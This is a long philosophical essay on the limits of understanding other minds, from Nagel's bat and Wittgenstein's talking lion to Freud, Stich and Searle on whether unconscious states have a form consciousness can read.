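While Davidson was concerned with speakers, Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, began with an animal that does not speak. Most people accept that bats have experiences, but many bats find their way by sonar, which works like none of our senses. Someone who imagines having webbed arms and spending the day upside down in an attic learns only what it would be like for a human being to behave like a bat. We can say that bats feel some versions of pain, fear, hunger and lust, but Nagel thinks these experiences also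 have a specific character for the bat that we cannot conceive.

To support this, he imagines intelligent Martians trying to form an idea of what it is like to be human. Their minds might be too unlike ours for them to succeed. If they concluded that there was nothing precise to know, we could tell from our own experience that they were wrong. We would make the same mistake about bats if we treated the limits of our imagination as limits on what bats experience. Nagel infers that there are "facts beyond the reach of human concepts". Some might remain beyond our reach even if our species lasted forever, because our minds are not built to form the necessary concepts.

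In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel extended the point beyond experience and named Davidson as an opponent. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) reconstructs his argument as follows. People who permanently have the mental age of a nine-year-old cannot grasp some truths that the rest of us understand. Other beings could exceed us by as much as we exceed those people, and they might understand things that we never could. Nagel regarded the opposite view, that whatever exists must be something we could conceive, as a form of idealism because it makes what exists depend on what human minds can conceive.

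Edward complains that Nagel explains why it is natural to believe in truths beyond us, but never answers Davidson's reason for doubting that belief, his appeal to Tarski. He also argues that we might be unable to understand a truth that our own language can express. He imagines a child who knows how to play chess and watches a player resign. Both players use the board to explain how the winner could have forced checkmate in four moves. The child knows every word in the explanation but cannot follow it and never will. Davidson could therefore accept that superior beings understand things that we cannot, as long as our language can express those things.

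The example shows that a sentence can be translated with no gaps in vocabulary and still not be understood. But the child's difficulty differs from ours with Wittgenstein's lion. The child presumably cannot keep enough moves in mind, whereas a lion's explanation of why it kills cubs may be short and easy to follow step by step.

### Must a thought be one that we could interpret?

Talking Martians are a better test of the dispute between Davidson and Nagel than bats, because bats make no assertions for anyone to translate. Suppose that the Martians exchange long signals and human linguists fail to translate any of them. Nagel can say that the Martians may well be thinking, since whether they think does not depend on us. Davidson would reply that we have not yet said what makes the signals express thoughts.

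Davidson's argument from charity shows at most that we could never have good evidence of radically alien thoughts. To conclude that such thoughts are impossible, he needs either the disputed claim about truth and translation or a general principle that a supposition makes sense only if we could have evidence for it. Nagel's Martians count against that principle. If they could interpret nothing we do, they might use the same reasoning to conclude, wrongly, that humans have no thoughts.

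But Nagel's examples are less alien than his conclusion suggests. We believe that bats have experiences because so much about them is familiar. Nagel says that he chose bats over wasps and flounders because people gradually lose confidence that animals further from us have any experience. In a footnote he allows that understanding other creatures is a matter of degree. Some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and someone who knew what that was like might be able to imagine roughly what a bat's sonar is like.

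A mind with nothing familiar about it is much harder to describe. Baron tries to describe one, which he calls the radical lion. It has the brainpower to think of itself as one individual among others in a world, but lives in a way that does not involve thinking in these terms at all. He admits that he has "no idea how he could do this". We can't rule out such a lion, but we also can't say what would make its inner life thought rather than just a lot of activity in a large brain.

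### Dennett's lion

Dennett (1996) suggests in *Kinds of Minds* that if a lion could talk, we might understand him "just fine", with the usual effort of translation. But he would tell us next to nothing about ordinary lions, because language would have made his mind so different from theirs. Language might even have given him a mind for the first time. Dennett presents this as a possibility to investigate and concedes that Wittgenstein may be right.

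Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, explains why words might make so much difference to what a creature can think. He recalls a cartoon in which one hippopotamus tells another that it keeps thinking it's Tuesday. No real hippopotamus could think that, but one that could *say* what it was thinking probably could. How much thought depends on words is partly a question for experiments. Most readers can easily picture a man climbing a rope with a dustbin over his head if asked to. Laboratory chimpanzees are familiar with men, ropes and dustbins, but Dennett does not know whether a chimpanzee could combine them in its mind without words.

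Dennett uses "understand" to mean roughly what a translator does, which Wittgenstein's traveller in the strange country can also do. So Dennett's claim does not contradict the reading of the lion remark that the drafts support. But it casts doubt on the common assumption that speech would simply reveal thoughts the lion already had. We may learn little about what a silent creature thinks by imagining that it can talk.

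Dennett also disputes the view that human thought must have fixed limits. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Colin McGinn argued that every other species has subjects it cannot understand, as birds cannot understand democracy, and that ours is unlikely to be an exception. Dennett replies that language lets each human brain draw on the work of countless others, and that we easily understand ideas that were unthinkable to the geniuses of our grandparents' generation. This weakens the comparison with birds, but it doesn't show that we have no limits, since Edward's chess-playing child has language and helpful teachers and still cannot see the checkmate.

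### A lion cub among people

Burns thought that we might come to understand lions by spending years with them. Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, instead imagined a lion growing up with us. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reprints the passage, which Collins wrote in 1996 during a dispute about whether a computer would need a body to be intelligent. He argued that lions would not talk about chairs as we do, because their knees don't bend like ours and they do not write or give lectures. But we would fail to understand a single lion because most of its friends and acquaintances had the bodies and interests of lions, not because of its own body. If we found a cub with the potential for conversation and brought it up among people, it would learn to talk about chairs as we do "in spite of its funny legs".

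Collins later called this kind of ability *interactional expertise*, meaning fluency in the language of a practice, which a person can acquire without taking part in the practice. He acquired some himself during nearly a decade among physicists who study gravitational waves, and then passed as one of them in an imitation game. In this test, judges try to tell a pretender from a real member of a group by their answers to questions. The test was easier for him because it excluded mathematical questions and the organisers edited the answers to remove obvious differences of style.

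Collins and Evans also tested people who had been blind from a very early age. They expected to find a point at which talk alone was no longer enough to master the language of a practice, and were surprised to find none. Their original example was the neurologist Oliver Sacks's patient Madeleine, who was almost totally disabled from birth but spoke fluently. They now call her case an unreliable source because Sacks was writing for a different purpose. The philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and Evan Selinger objected that even Madeleine had a body with a front and a back, so her case does not show that someone with no body could learn a language. This objection does not affect the cub, which also has a front and a back.

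These tests measure only how well someone can converse. Collins and Evans do not claim that talk alone teaches anyone to ride a bicycle, and a blind man who can discuss sunsets as well as his neighbours may still not know what it is like to see one. The tests therefore do not refute Nagel's point about experience, but they are evidence against the idea that a creature needs our kind of body to join in our conversations.

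The claim also holds only for individuals. Collins and Evans suspect that a practice's language withers or becomes distorted when its speakers lose contact with practitioners. One cub in a human family could talk about chairs indefinitely, but a pride of such lions living alone, none of which used chairs, would probably end up talking about something else.

Collins assumes that the cub can learn a language, which real lions can't. He does not say how it would feel about killing another male's cubs. Growing up among people might make it as horrified as we are, or it might describe the killing in fluent English and see nothing wrong with it. If it shared our horror, we could understand it, but by Dennett's reasoning we would learn even less about ordinary lions from it.

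### Partial failures

Failures of understanding can still be common. Davidson accepts that translation can break down in places, and says that we can be clear about these breakdowns because the rest of the translation works. For example, "nothing happened" stood out to Jonathan Lear as a puzzling remark because he could make sense of so much else that Plenty Coups said.

Wittgenstein's lion is also only partly unintelligible to us. Davidson has not proved that there couldn't be a language we could never understand at all, but nobody has said what would make it a language.

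Davidson and Nagel were writing about other speakers and other animals, but something similar may hold within one person, at least for unconscious states. The sister who thinks her brother resents their father relies on understanding a good deal about him. If the supposed resentment had no intelligible connection with anything he did, felt or believed, she would have no reason to call it resentment. Requiring such a connection is a weaker condition than the American philosopher John Searle's demand that a mental state be able to become conscious, because the brother might never be able to feel the resentment as his own.

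That condition does not apply to the processing that compares the images in his two eyes, because scientists identify that processing without crediting it with mostly true beliefs. Davidson's argument therefore gives no reason to expect that he would understand any of it if he had access to it.

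## What does it mean to say that unconscious states have no form the conscious mind can read?

People are not aware of their visual system comparing the images in their two eyes. This may be because the comparison never takes the form of a thought, an image or a sentence, so the conscious mind could do nothing with it even if it had access to it. If unconscious wishes were like this too, gaining access to them would not let us understand them.

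No single text sets out this argument in full, so the version below is a reconstruction. Not all of the writers it draws on would have accepted its conclusion.

1. Conscious thinking comes in a few forms, mainly words, images and feelings.
2. Much of the mind's processing uses other forms.
3. Something in one of these other forms can become conscious only if the mind recasts it as words, an image or a feeling.
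4. The recast version is a new state and no longer the original one.
5. So nobody is ever conscious of the original state itself.

The claim about conscious forms comes mainly from the linguist Ray Jackendoff. The psychologist Karl Lashley and the philosopher Stephen Stich support the claim about hidden processing, and Sigmund Freud supports the claim about recasting. Stich also gives a reason to think that recasting produces a new state.

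The conclusion concerns only what we are conscious of. We might still understand the original state through a translation, as most English readers of Tolstoy understand his novels.

### The voice in the head

Jackendoff argues that the many people who say they think in words are noticing the sound of the words, which has consonants, vowels and stress and belongs to a particular language. "The form of the thought itself is not conscious", he says in Tufts Now's *Exploring the Thought Bubble* (2012). He had earlier told Tufts Journal (2008) that the words we experience as our thoughts are "the puppet show", and that the real work happens unconsciously.

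One of his examples is the pair "Joe jumped until the bell rang" and "Joe jumped when the bell rang". Readers infer that Joe jumped repeatedly in the first sentence and only once in the second, although the verb is the same. They see the difference almost at once but have no idea how they worked it out.

Lashley argued that "no activity of mind is ever conscious", a dictum that Dennett repeats. We can think a thought in dactylic hexameter, the metre of Homer's epics, but the line just comes to us, and we have no inkling of how we produce it.

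Lashley's dictum does not show that unconscious processes lack a readable form. It implies that we are aware of results and not of the activity that produces them, but that activity could still use the same forms as the results. Someone in the next room might do a sum in ordinary numerals and push only the answer under the door. We would have no access to the working, but we could read it if we saw it.

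Jackendoff does make a claim about form. According to a review of his book *Consciousness and the Computational Mind* (1987), he places consciousness at an intermediate level of the mind, not in a central processor at the top, as is commonly thought. For language, that level is the sound structure of words, which lies between the raw noise and the meaning. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* explains that he thinks we also experience a few other features, such as whether a voice is real or imagined and whether it is our own, but not the meaning of what we say. Francis Crick and Christof Koch later took up the idea in *The Unconscious Homunculus* (2000), which applied it to the visual system of macaque monkeys and discussed how to test it.

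Philosophers and psychologists have argued for centuries about whether concepts ever enter consciousness. Kemmerer (2015), in *Are we ever aware of concepts?*, defends the conservative view that we are aware only of sensations, movements and emotions, and of images of them. On the liberal view, thinking a thought has a feel of its own, beyond any words or pictures that go with it. Conservatives argue that believing 17 is prime feels no different from believing 19 is prime, and that nobody can picture a chair in general, only a particular chair seen from a particular side. Liberals can accept the point about chairs, because they don't claim that being aware of a concept means picturing it.

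Kemmerer also appeals to patients with damage to the front of the temporal lobes. They can still see the faces of famous people but have trouble recognising them, which Kemmerer takes to suggest that the concept of Bill Clinton adds nothing to the sight of his face. These cases show that a person can have the visual experience without the concept, but recognition might still add something to the experience of people who do recognise him. A patient who stopped recognising her own brother would probably say that something was missing when he came in, and the two sides would disagree about whether to count what was missing as part of her experience.

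If the conservatives are right, the meaning of *every* thought is unconscious, including the thoughts we understand best. A woman who thinks "The shop shuts at six" would be aware at most of the sound of the words and perhaps an image of the shop, yet she knows exactly what she means and walks faster. So she could understand a meaning that has no form she experiences. Jackendoff's theory may explain why we can't watch ourselves think, but it gives no reason to expect an unconscious wish to be harder to understand than the thought about the shop.

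### States that the rest of the mind cannot use

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, offers a better description of what an unreadable state might be. He discusses states that help to produce our beliefs without being beliefs themselves, and calls them *subdoxastic*, from the Greek word for belief.

One of his examples comes from Bela Julesz's experiments on depth perception. Julesz showed each eye a grid of 100 by 100 cells filled at random with black and white dots. When the two grids were identical, people saw a flat pattern. When he moved a section of one grid sideways, that section seemed to stand in front of the rest or behind it, depending on the direction. Because the dots were random, neither grid alone gave any clue to depth, so the visual system must have measured the difference between the two. But "awareness stops at the level of apparent comparative depth", as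 Stich puts it, and the viewers could say only that some dots looked nearer.

He thinks subdoxastic states differ from beliefs both in being outside awareness and in being largely isolated from the rest of what a person thinks. Beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose you believe that if English has a certain rule of grammar, then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Suppose also that English does have this rule, and that whatever part of your mind handles grammar has stored it. You will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, though you probably would if you read about the rule in a textbook and believed it.

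The same could be true of the order of adjectives. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that English speakers say "cute old purple house" and not "purple old cute house", though most are unaware of this ability. Whatever guides them when they speak doesn't help them state the rule if a foreign friend asks for it.

On this account, a state has no readable form if the person cannot use it as a premise, doubt it, or combine it with other things they know. This is easier to test than a claim about the code in which the brain stores information, because we know much less about that code. It also allows readability to come in degrees. The measurement of the dots affects how near they look and perhaps a few other features of the scene, while the belief that one dot is further to the left can affect almost anything.

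Stich allows that subdoxastic processes may resemble reasoning. The philosopher Gilbert Harman had argued that perception involves inference all the way down to the stimulation of the retina, which gives us some reason to call even that stimulation a belief. Stich thinks Harman may be right about the inference, but he denies that only beliefs can take part in inference. So the visual system could, in a sense, make inferences about the dots without giving the viewer any reasons.

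Freud's unconscious beliefs are different. Stich has some doubts about psychoanalysis, but he observes that it assumes a mechanism that blocks the normal route from belief to awareness. Without the block, the person could state the belief. Stich is much more reluctant to accept beliefs that are by nature closed to consciousness, and Searle later extended this reluctance into a principle about all mental states. By this standard, a son's unconscious belief that his father preferred his sister has a readable form but is out of his reach, while a rule of grammar that nobody has ever taught him has no readable form.

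### When a recast state is a new state

An experiment by the psychologist Eckhard Hess gives the best support for the claim that recasting creates a new state. He showed men two nearly identical photographs of a woman, one of which he had retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but could not say why, and most could not point to any difference between the photographs.

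Stich grants that some of the men might have noticed the pupils if someone had asked about them. He contrasts this with asking a woman for her mother's maiden name, which only brings to mind something she already knew. A question about pupil size more likely makes the men look again and form a new belief. That belief contains the same information as the state that had influenced their judgement, but it is a different state.

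In *Consciousness*, the philosopher Patricia Churchland (1983) writes that she felt no "instant rush of recognition" when she learned of Hess's result. She felt more like an observer learning how some part of the animal world behaves, though that part was herself.

But the men can still learn everything that matters from a new state. If one of them says "Her pupils are bigger in this one", he has stated what his visual system had detected, and it is hard to see what he has failed to understand. The argument's conclusion may then be true but harmless. Similarly, nobody has read *War and Peace* in English in Tolstoy's own words, but people who read it in translation can still understand the novel.

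Someone who learns what an unconscious state contains may still be unable to express that state in a judgement. The Brains Blog's *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* points out that someone who believes something is disposed to judge it true when they consider it, and the judgement expresses the belief. A subdoxastic state does not produce such a disposition. A linguist who has discovered a rule of English by studying examples can state it, and the same rule may well guide her speech. But her statement only happens to match what her mind has stored, because she would state a rule of Hopi in the same way even if it had never guided her speech.

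### Freud's things and words

Freud gave the best-known account of how something unconscious takes a conscious form. In *The Unconscious* (1915), he distinguishes *thing-presentations* from *word-presentations*. The thing-presentation of a dog consists of memory images of dogs, or of more remote traces of such memories. The word-presentation is the word "dog". He first drew the contrast in *On Aphasia* (1891), a book on speech disorders. No Subject's *Word-presentation* explains that he thought of the thing-presentation as an open collection of images and the word-presentation as closed.

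Freud had previously considered two other explanations of the difference between conscious and unconscious ideas. The mind might keep two copies of an idea in different places, or it might keep one copy that could be in either of two conditions. In 1915 he rejected both and proposed that a conscious idea consists of the thing-presentation together with the word that belongs to it, while an unconscious idea is "the presentation of the thing alone". On this account, repression denies the idea "translation into words".

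Freud arrived at this by thinking about schizophrenia. He thought that some patients connected things because the same word applied to them, even when the things looked nothing alike. A patient might treat the pores of the skin as a symbol of the vagina because "a hole is a hole". He concluded that these patients had kept their words but lost their connection to the things those words named. This suggested to him that the word and the thing were separate parts of an ordinary conscious idea.

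Freud thought words were important because some thoughts are so far removed from perception that they can become conscious only through a link with words we have heard, as de Mijolla-Mellor explains in *Unconscious, The*. For example, we can picture a dog, but not what "unless" or "on the whole" means. Jackendoff also thinks that the sound of words makes us aware of our thoughts, although he would add that their meaning stays unconscious even then.

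Churchland doubts that consciousness has any special connection with language, because animals, small children and some people who have lost their speech through brain damage all seem to be conscious. This is a good objection to the claim that all consciousness depends on words. It is less damaging to the narrower claim that we need words to become aware of abstract thoughts, since a dog seeing its food is not having an abstract thought.

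Freud therefore supports the claim that an unconscious idea needs recasting, but he gives little support to the rest of the argument. The contents of his unconscious are largely images and traces of images, and the conscious mind can have images too. He also doesn't think that the original disappears when an idea becomes conscious. The conscious idea still contains the thing-presentation, and the word is added to it like a caption under a photograph. He believed that psychoanalysts did this kind of translation every day. For Freud, resistance keeps a repressed wish out of consciousness, and an idea without words is one that the person has so far refused to put into words.

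### A delay of 261 microseconds

Hearing is a clearer example of something that reaches consciousness only in another form. Wittgenstein's listener could tell that a sound came from the left because it was louder in one ear. People with normal hearing usually rely more on the difference in when the sound reaches each ear.

Suppose that someone claps their hands 30° to the right of straight ahead. The sound reaches the right ear first. To get to the left ear it has to travel further, partly in a straight line and partly round the head. If the head is a sphere of radius r and the angle θ is in radians, the straight part adds r sin θ and the curved part adds rθ. Dividing the extra distance by the speed of sound, c, gives the delay:

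delay = (r/c)(θ + sin θ)

*Modelling of Human Low Frequency Sound Localization Acuity* uses an adult head radius of 8.75 cm. Sound travels through room-temperature air at about 343 metres per second, so r/c is about 255 microseconds. An angle of 30° is 0.524 radians and its sine is 0.5, so the delay is 255 × 1.024, or about 261 microseconds (roughly a quarter of a millisecond). For a clap directly to one side, the same formula gives about 656 microseconds.

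These figures are approximate because heads are not spheres and the delay varies with pitch. To simulate moving sources with low tones, *Movement and perceptual strategies to intercept virtual sound sources* uses a different formula, which gives about 383 microseconds at 30°. The example works equally well with either number.

The hearer notices no delay. He hears one clap, somewhere to his right. Yet people can hear longer delays between the ears. According to *Binaural Fusion and Listening Effort in Children Who Use Bilateral Cochlear Implants*, people who listen to clicks through earphones begin to hear two sounds when the delay exceeds about one millisecond. *Relating age and hearing loss to monaural, bilateral, and binaural temporal sensitivity* likewise predicts that young listeners with normal hearing will perceive two signals at a delay of four milliseconds. So consciousness has a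 form for delays, which is one sound followed by another. We hear the longer delays in that form and the shorter ones as a direction.

If the hearer heard the delay of 261 microseconds instead of the direction, he would be worse off. He would know that the sound had reached his right ear first, but to calculate where to look he would need to know the size of his head. For a child whose head has a radius of 7 cm, a clap at 30° produces a delay of only about 209 microseconds, which in an adult would mean a clap at about 24°. On the spherical model, a clap 30° to the right of straight behind him would also produce exactly the same delay as one 30° to the right of straight ahead.

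Someone who knows the formula can make good use of the delay. *Estimating speaker direction on a humanoid robot with binaural acoustic signals* describes a robot that uses a version of this model to estimate where a speaker is from the difference in when sound reaches each of its microphones. A student of acoustics would also understand the figure, so people can understand the delay. But most people could not use it in raw form unless they could learn to read it by practice, as the philosopher Paul Churchland thought people might learn to introspect their brain states.

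If the hearer noticed the delay as well as the direction, he would learn something about how he locates sounds, which could occasionally help him. An engineer can make a sound in headphones seem to come from the left by delaying it in the right ear, and a listener who noticed the delay would have some idea of how the trick worked. Noticing such cues could also correct mistaken theories. Churchland describes 1944 experiments by Supa, Cotzin and Dallenbach with blind people who were skilled at avoiding obstacles. Some had no idea how they did it, and others were convinced that they felt changes in air pressure. But they lost the ability entirely when their ears were plugged, because they had been using echoes. Hearing the echoes as echoes would not have made them better at avoiding walls, but it would have given them the right explanation.

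### The chemist and the snake

In *The Kekulé Problem*, the American novelist Cormac McCarthy (2017) retells the story of August Kekulé, a German chemist who was trying to work out the structure of the benzene molecule. Kekulé fell asleep in front of the fire, dreamed of a snake with its tail in its mouth, and woke up realising that the molecule was a ring. McCarthy argues that the unconscious must understand language, or it would not have understood the problem. He asks why, in that case, it showed Kekulé an image instead of telling him the answer in words.

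He answers that the unconscious is "just not used to giving verbal instructions". It had been running our ancestors' lives for about two million years, while language is perhaps a hundred thousand years old. He adds that pictures have advantages, since we can recall a whole picture but not a whole essay, and that a puzzling dream makes us think.

McCarthy thinks the unconscious could speak but prefers not to, which is different from saying that its states have no form the conscious mind can read. But he also gives some evidence that we store knowledge in a form other than words. People can discuss a book at length without remembering a sentence of it, and someone who asks "How can I put this?" apparently has something to say before finding the words for it.

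The story of Kekulé's dream may not be true. A reader who commented on a later discussion of the essay had looked into it and found that Kekulé told several inconsistent versions, including one in which he was daydreaming, not asleep. Chemists had apparently already drawn the core of benzene as a circle, and Kekulé may have known this, so he may have had the idea of a ring before he imagined the snake. Even if he did have the dream, it could have been a coincidence that he used when he woke up. The dream is therefore weak evidence that the unconscious solves problems, though McCarthy's question would still make sense about a better documented case.

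In *A Linguist Responds to Cormac McCarthy* (2017), published in Nautilus the following month, the linguist Julie Sedivy replied that the unconscious is not fundamentally non-verbal. People learn and process language mostly without being aware of it. For example, English speakers understand "red dog" by using a rule for combining adjectives with nouns, but few could state the rule. McCarthy answered his critics in *Cormac McCarthy Returns to the Kekulé Problem* (2017), where he denied ever calling the unconscious "language free". He was right, since his puzzle assumes that the unconscious understands language. But Sedivy's point still makes his solution less plausible. If unconscious processes put together nearly every sentence we say, as McCarthy believed, it is odd to explain the snake by their lack of practice with words.

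In Conscious Entities' *The Kekulé Problem*, Peter Hankins thinks that McCarthy separates the conscious and the unconscious too sharply. He sees them as the "talky" and silent parts of a single process, in which anything that takes the form of language is automatically conscious. On this view, Kekulé's unconscious *did* give him the answer in words, something like "By golly, benzene is a ring!", which came to him as his own thought. A further message from the unconscious would only have repeated that thought.

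"Automatically" is too strong, because being in words does not guarantee that something is conscious. Kemmerer notes that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene helped to show that people can process the meanings of words and phrases without being aware of them. *Unconscious gaps in Jackendoff's "How language helps us think"?* (1996) criticizes Jackendoff for not considering whether people might use a natural language unconsciously. Hankins could restrict his claim to sentences that we hear in our heads, but these are conscious by definition. His best point does not depend on the stronger claim. It is that Kekulé was not waiting for a message from somebody else, and that the words that came to him were his own.

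Another reader of Conscious Entities suggested that the snake was not a message. Some part of Kekulé's brain may have settled on ring-like structures, and rings then appeared in his dream, much as a program trained to recognise dogs will find dogs in random noise. This would explain the image without assuming a sender that had to choose between pictures and words.

In any case, Kekulé's snake is a poor example of something without a readable form, because he saw it clearly and could have drawn it. If he had any difficulty, it was in connecting the snake with benzene.

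### The lion and one's own unconscious

Later writers, not Wittgenstein, compared the lion with the unconscious. The strength of the comparison depends on why we would fail to understand the lion.

The comparison with the lion works badly if we can't understand the lion because its form of life is alien to us, as Glock thought. A man's unconscious wishes are shaped by the same body, parents and memories as his conscious ones. If he unconsciously resents his father, it is for things that happened to him. McCarthy wonders whether we could translate the language of intelligent beings from another part of the universe, who might not share our ways of describing the world. There is no similar reason to worry about wishes formed in our own lives. Burns thought that years of shared life might help us to understand lions. If so, we should understand our own unconscious very well, because we have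 lived with it all our lives.

The comparison with an alien life has some force if many of the wishes that interest psychoanalysts date from early childhood, since an adult may find a two-year-old's terrors very strange. But every adult was once that age, and parents understand a good deal about their two-year-olds.

In a passage from his *New Introductory Lectures* that Freud File reprints, Freud writes that we have the same relation to our unconscious processes as to "a psychical process in another person", except that they are our own. But LacanOnline's *The Unconscious of ‘Things’* (2018) takes him to have held in 1915 that the unconscious is less like another person than like a thing. The two statements are compatible if the first is about how we learn of the unconscious, by inference, and the second is about what we find. Still, a thing, unlike another person or a talking lion, could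 not tell us something that we failed to understand.

This is also the trouble with applying the lion remark to subpersonal processes. Baker and Hacker thought that a lion's noises would not count as speech, and a delay between a sound's arrival at each ear certainly does not. Wittgenstein held in PI §281 that only a living human being, or what behaves like one, can be said to see, hear, or be conscious or unconscious. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some philosophers have used this remark against psychologists who say that parts of the brain judge or decide. Dennett replied that parts of the brain do things so much like guessing and deciding that it is reasonable to stretch the words to cover them. Even if he is right, Wittgenstein's remark is about a lion that talks, and the auditory system does not *tell* the hearer anything about a delay.

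Dennett's own view, that learning to speak would give the lion a different mind, fits the claim about recasting much better. Once the uneasy woman on the doorstep can say "I'm worried about the stove", her unease is a worry about something in particular, and she may no longer be able to tell whether it was one before. Putting a vague state into words can make it more definite, and the words are then a poor guide to the earlier state. This doesn't always happen; finding the name for a colour, for example, doesn't usually change how the colour looks.

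The comparison works best on the reading that Wittgenstein's drafts support, in which someone could express everything within them and we still might not understand. Suppose the man who is angry about his brother's wedding learns, in plain sentences, that he unconsciously wants his brother to stay at home and feels that the bride is taking his brother away. This knowledge is in a form he can read, and he might accept all of it as true, yet still be baffled that it should matter so much to him at forty.

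The angry man's position still differs somewhat from ours with the lion. We lack the lion's ease about killing the cubs, whereas he already has the feeling but cannot find a good reason for it. The son who repeats his sister's theory that he resents their father is closer to our position. He understands the sentence and can see why a son might feel that way, but when he looks for the resentment in himself, he doesn't find it.

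## Can a process that a person can never report be mental, or even conscious?

Suppose the son who looks for his resentment never finds it, at any age and with any amount of help. His sister might say he has a thought that is permanently closed to him. Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), argues that no thought is closed to its owner in principle, because a state that could never become conscious is only brain activity. Bernardo Kastrup argues instead that states a person can never report may already be conscious.

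If Searle is right, the permanently unconscious part of the mind contains nothing for us to misunderstand, whereas on Kastrup's view it may contain experiences we never learn about.

### Searle's connection principle

Searle holds that every unconscious mental state must be one that could in principle become conscious. He calls this the *connection principle*. It applies to states with *intentionality*, the philosophers' term for being about something, as a belief can be about Denver or a desire about water. His original argument, published in 1990, has six steps:

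1. Some things really are about something, while others only behave as if they were. Water running downhill behaves as if it were looking for the easiest route, but it isn't looking for anything.
2. Every state that really is about something has an *aspectual shape*, meaning that it presents its object in one particular way.
3. No description of a person's behaviour or neurons amounts to a description of aspectual shape.
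4. While a mental state is unconscious, nothing of it exists except states and processes of the brain.
5. So an unconscious state can have an aspectual shape only in the sense that it could become a conscious thought with that shape.
6. An unconscious mental state is therefore a feature of the brain that is able to cause such a conscious thought.

The 1992 book adds a new second step, which is that we are speaking literally when we say that someone has an unconscious belief or wish.

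Aspectual shape is easiest to see in a desire. A man may want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H2O, perhaps because he has never heard of hydrogen. Water and H2O are the same liquid, but he wants it *as* water. His behaviour can't show this, because anything he does to get water is also a way of getting H2O. Asking him which he wants doesn't settle it either, since we would need to know what he means by the two words. Searle imagines a scientist whose perfect brain scanner shows that the man wants water and not H2O. Even she would be inferring the desire from a law that connects certain patterns of neurons with certain desires, since a description of the neurons would not itself describe the desire.

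The third and fourth steps seem to make unconscious beliefs impossible. A man in a dreamless sleep still believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado. His belief has an aspectual shape, but the only thing happening in his head is neural activity, which has none. Searle responds by treating the belief as a capacity. We call the liquid in a closed bottle bleach because it would take the color out of a shirt. Similarly, we say that the sleeper believes something because his brain can produce the conscious thought.

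Searle uses "in principle" broadly, since he allows that repression or brain damage may block the thought permanently. The son's resentment would therefore count as mental if his brain would make him consciously resentful when nothing blocked it. Searle calls such states the *shallow unconscious*. The *deep unconscious* would consist of mental states that could not become conscious even in principle, and he thinks there are none.

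On Searle's view, when a man locates a clap by the 261-microsecond delay between his ears, his auditory system does not literally work anything out. Neurons fire, and he hears a clap on his right. There is no reasoning for him to follow, just as a river does no reasoning about the slope it runs down. Shallow unconscious states would be readable, because each counts as the state it is by virtue of the conscious thought it could cause. Every thought would therefore have a readable form, though a person could still fail to understand a thought in the way that the angry man fails to understand why his brother's wedding matters to him.

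### What "in principle" allows

Searle imagines people whose brains are in exactly the state ours are in when we want water, but are built so that these people never become conscious of wanting it. They still go looking for water. Searle says they do have the desire, because that brain state can cause a conscious desire and something is merely blocking it.

The American philosopher Ned Block replied that this answer admits everything Searle wanted to exclude. In many English accents, "finger" has a hard *g* and "singer" does not. If you tell speakers with such an accent that "to bling" means to look under tables, they will call someone who does it a "blinger", without a hard *g*. They can't have memorised the pronunciation of a word they have never heard, so they may be following an unconscious rule. If members of another species followed the rule consciously, and their brains were then in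 the same state as ours, by Searle's reasoning we too would merely be blocked from becoming conscious of the rule. Block could make the same argument about any process in the deep unconscious.

Searle might insist that only real people count, and that nobody is conscious of applying the rule. But then whether an English speaker's grammar is mental would depend on whether a more conscious species exists elsewhere, which seems irrelevant to what is going on in the speaker.

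In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, the American philosophers Fodor and Lepore find a related ambiguity. The principle might require only that somebody could consciously have a thought with the same content. In that case it excludes very little, since linguists consciously think about rules of grammar. Or it might require that the very same state could have been conscious. This is a real restriction, but the principle may then be false for reasons unrelated to intentionality.

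Their example is having a word on the tip of one's tongue. People in this state guess the word's first letter and number of syllables much better than chance. On a standard explanation, the mind's representation of the word is active, but not active enough to become conscious. When it becomes conscious, it has very different effects, which perhaps make it a different kind of state. A whisper and a shout can carry the same words, but a whisper probably could not have *been* a shout. Fodor and Lepore don't claim to know whether the unconscious representation could have been a conscious one. They need only the possibility that it couldn't, which resembles Stich's suggestion that the men who learned about the enlarged pupils formed a new belief.

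### Whether only consciousness could do it

The fifth step of Searle's argument is the most doubtful. If neurons alone do not give an unconscious state its aspectual shape, something else must. In *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, Ludwig (1993) points out that Searle needs a further premise, that nothing except possible consciousness could provide it, and worries that this premise may rest on a failure of imagination. Fodor and Lepore put the objection more bluntly, saying that Searle has not explained "why it shouldn't be relative humidity or time of day instead".

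Ludwig's main objection is that Searle isn't entitled to claim that neurons are not enough for aspectual shape. Searle accepts that the brain causes our conscious thoughts, including their aspectual shape. He may mean that aspectual shape doesn't follow *logically* from facts about neurons. But that is also true of conscious thoughts, which neurons do cause, so neurons might also cause the aspectual shape of unconscious thoughts. Or he may mean that neurons cannot *cause* aspectual shape. If he means this about all neurons, then our conscious thoughts have no aspectual shape either. If he means it only about the neurons involved in unconscious states, he has assumed what he set out to prove.

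In an abstract published two years later, *The ontology of aspectual shape*, Kurthen and Linke (1995) accuse Searle of confusing three senses of "ontology": whether something is a fact, what makes it the particular thing it is, and whether it is present in experience. Searle's sleeper can illustrate the charge. The claim that only neurons are active in his head is about what exists. The claim that his belief is about Denver under a certain description is about which belief it is, and the claim that he is not experiencing it is about what is present in experience. The apparent contradiction arises only if answering one of these questions also answers the others.

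*Searle and the "deep unconscious"* answers Searle with the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory of proper functions, which defines intentionality without reference to consciousness. Roughly, a state represents something because of the job that states of its kind were selected to do. Cells in the auditory system might then represent the direction of a sound because turning the head the right way helped our ancestors survive. But this does not obviously solve Searle's problem, because thirst's job of getting water into the body is also the job of getting H2O into it.

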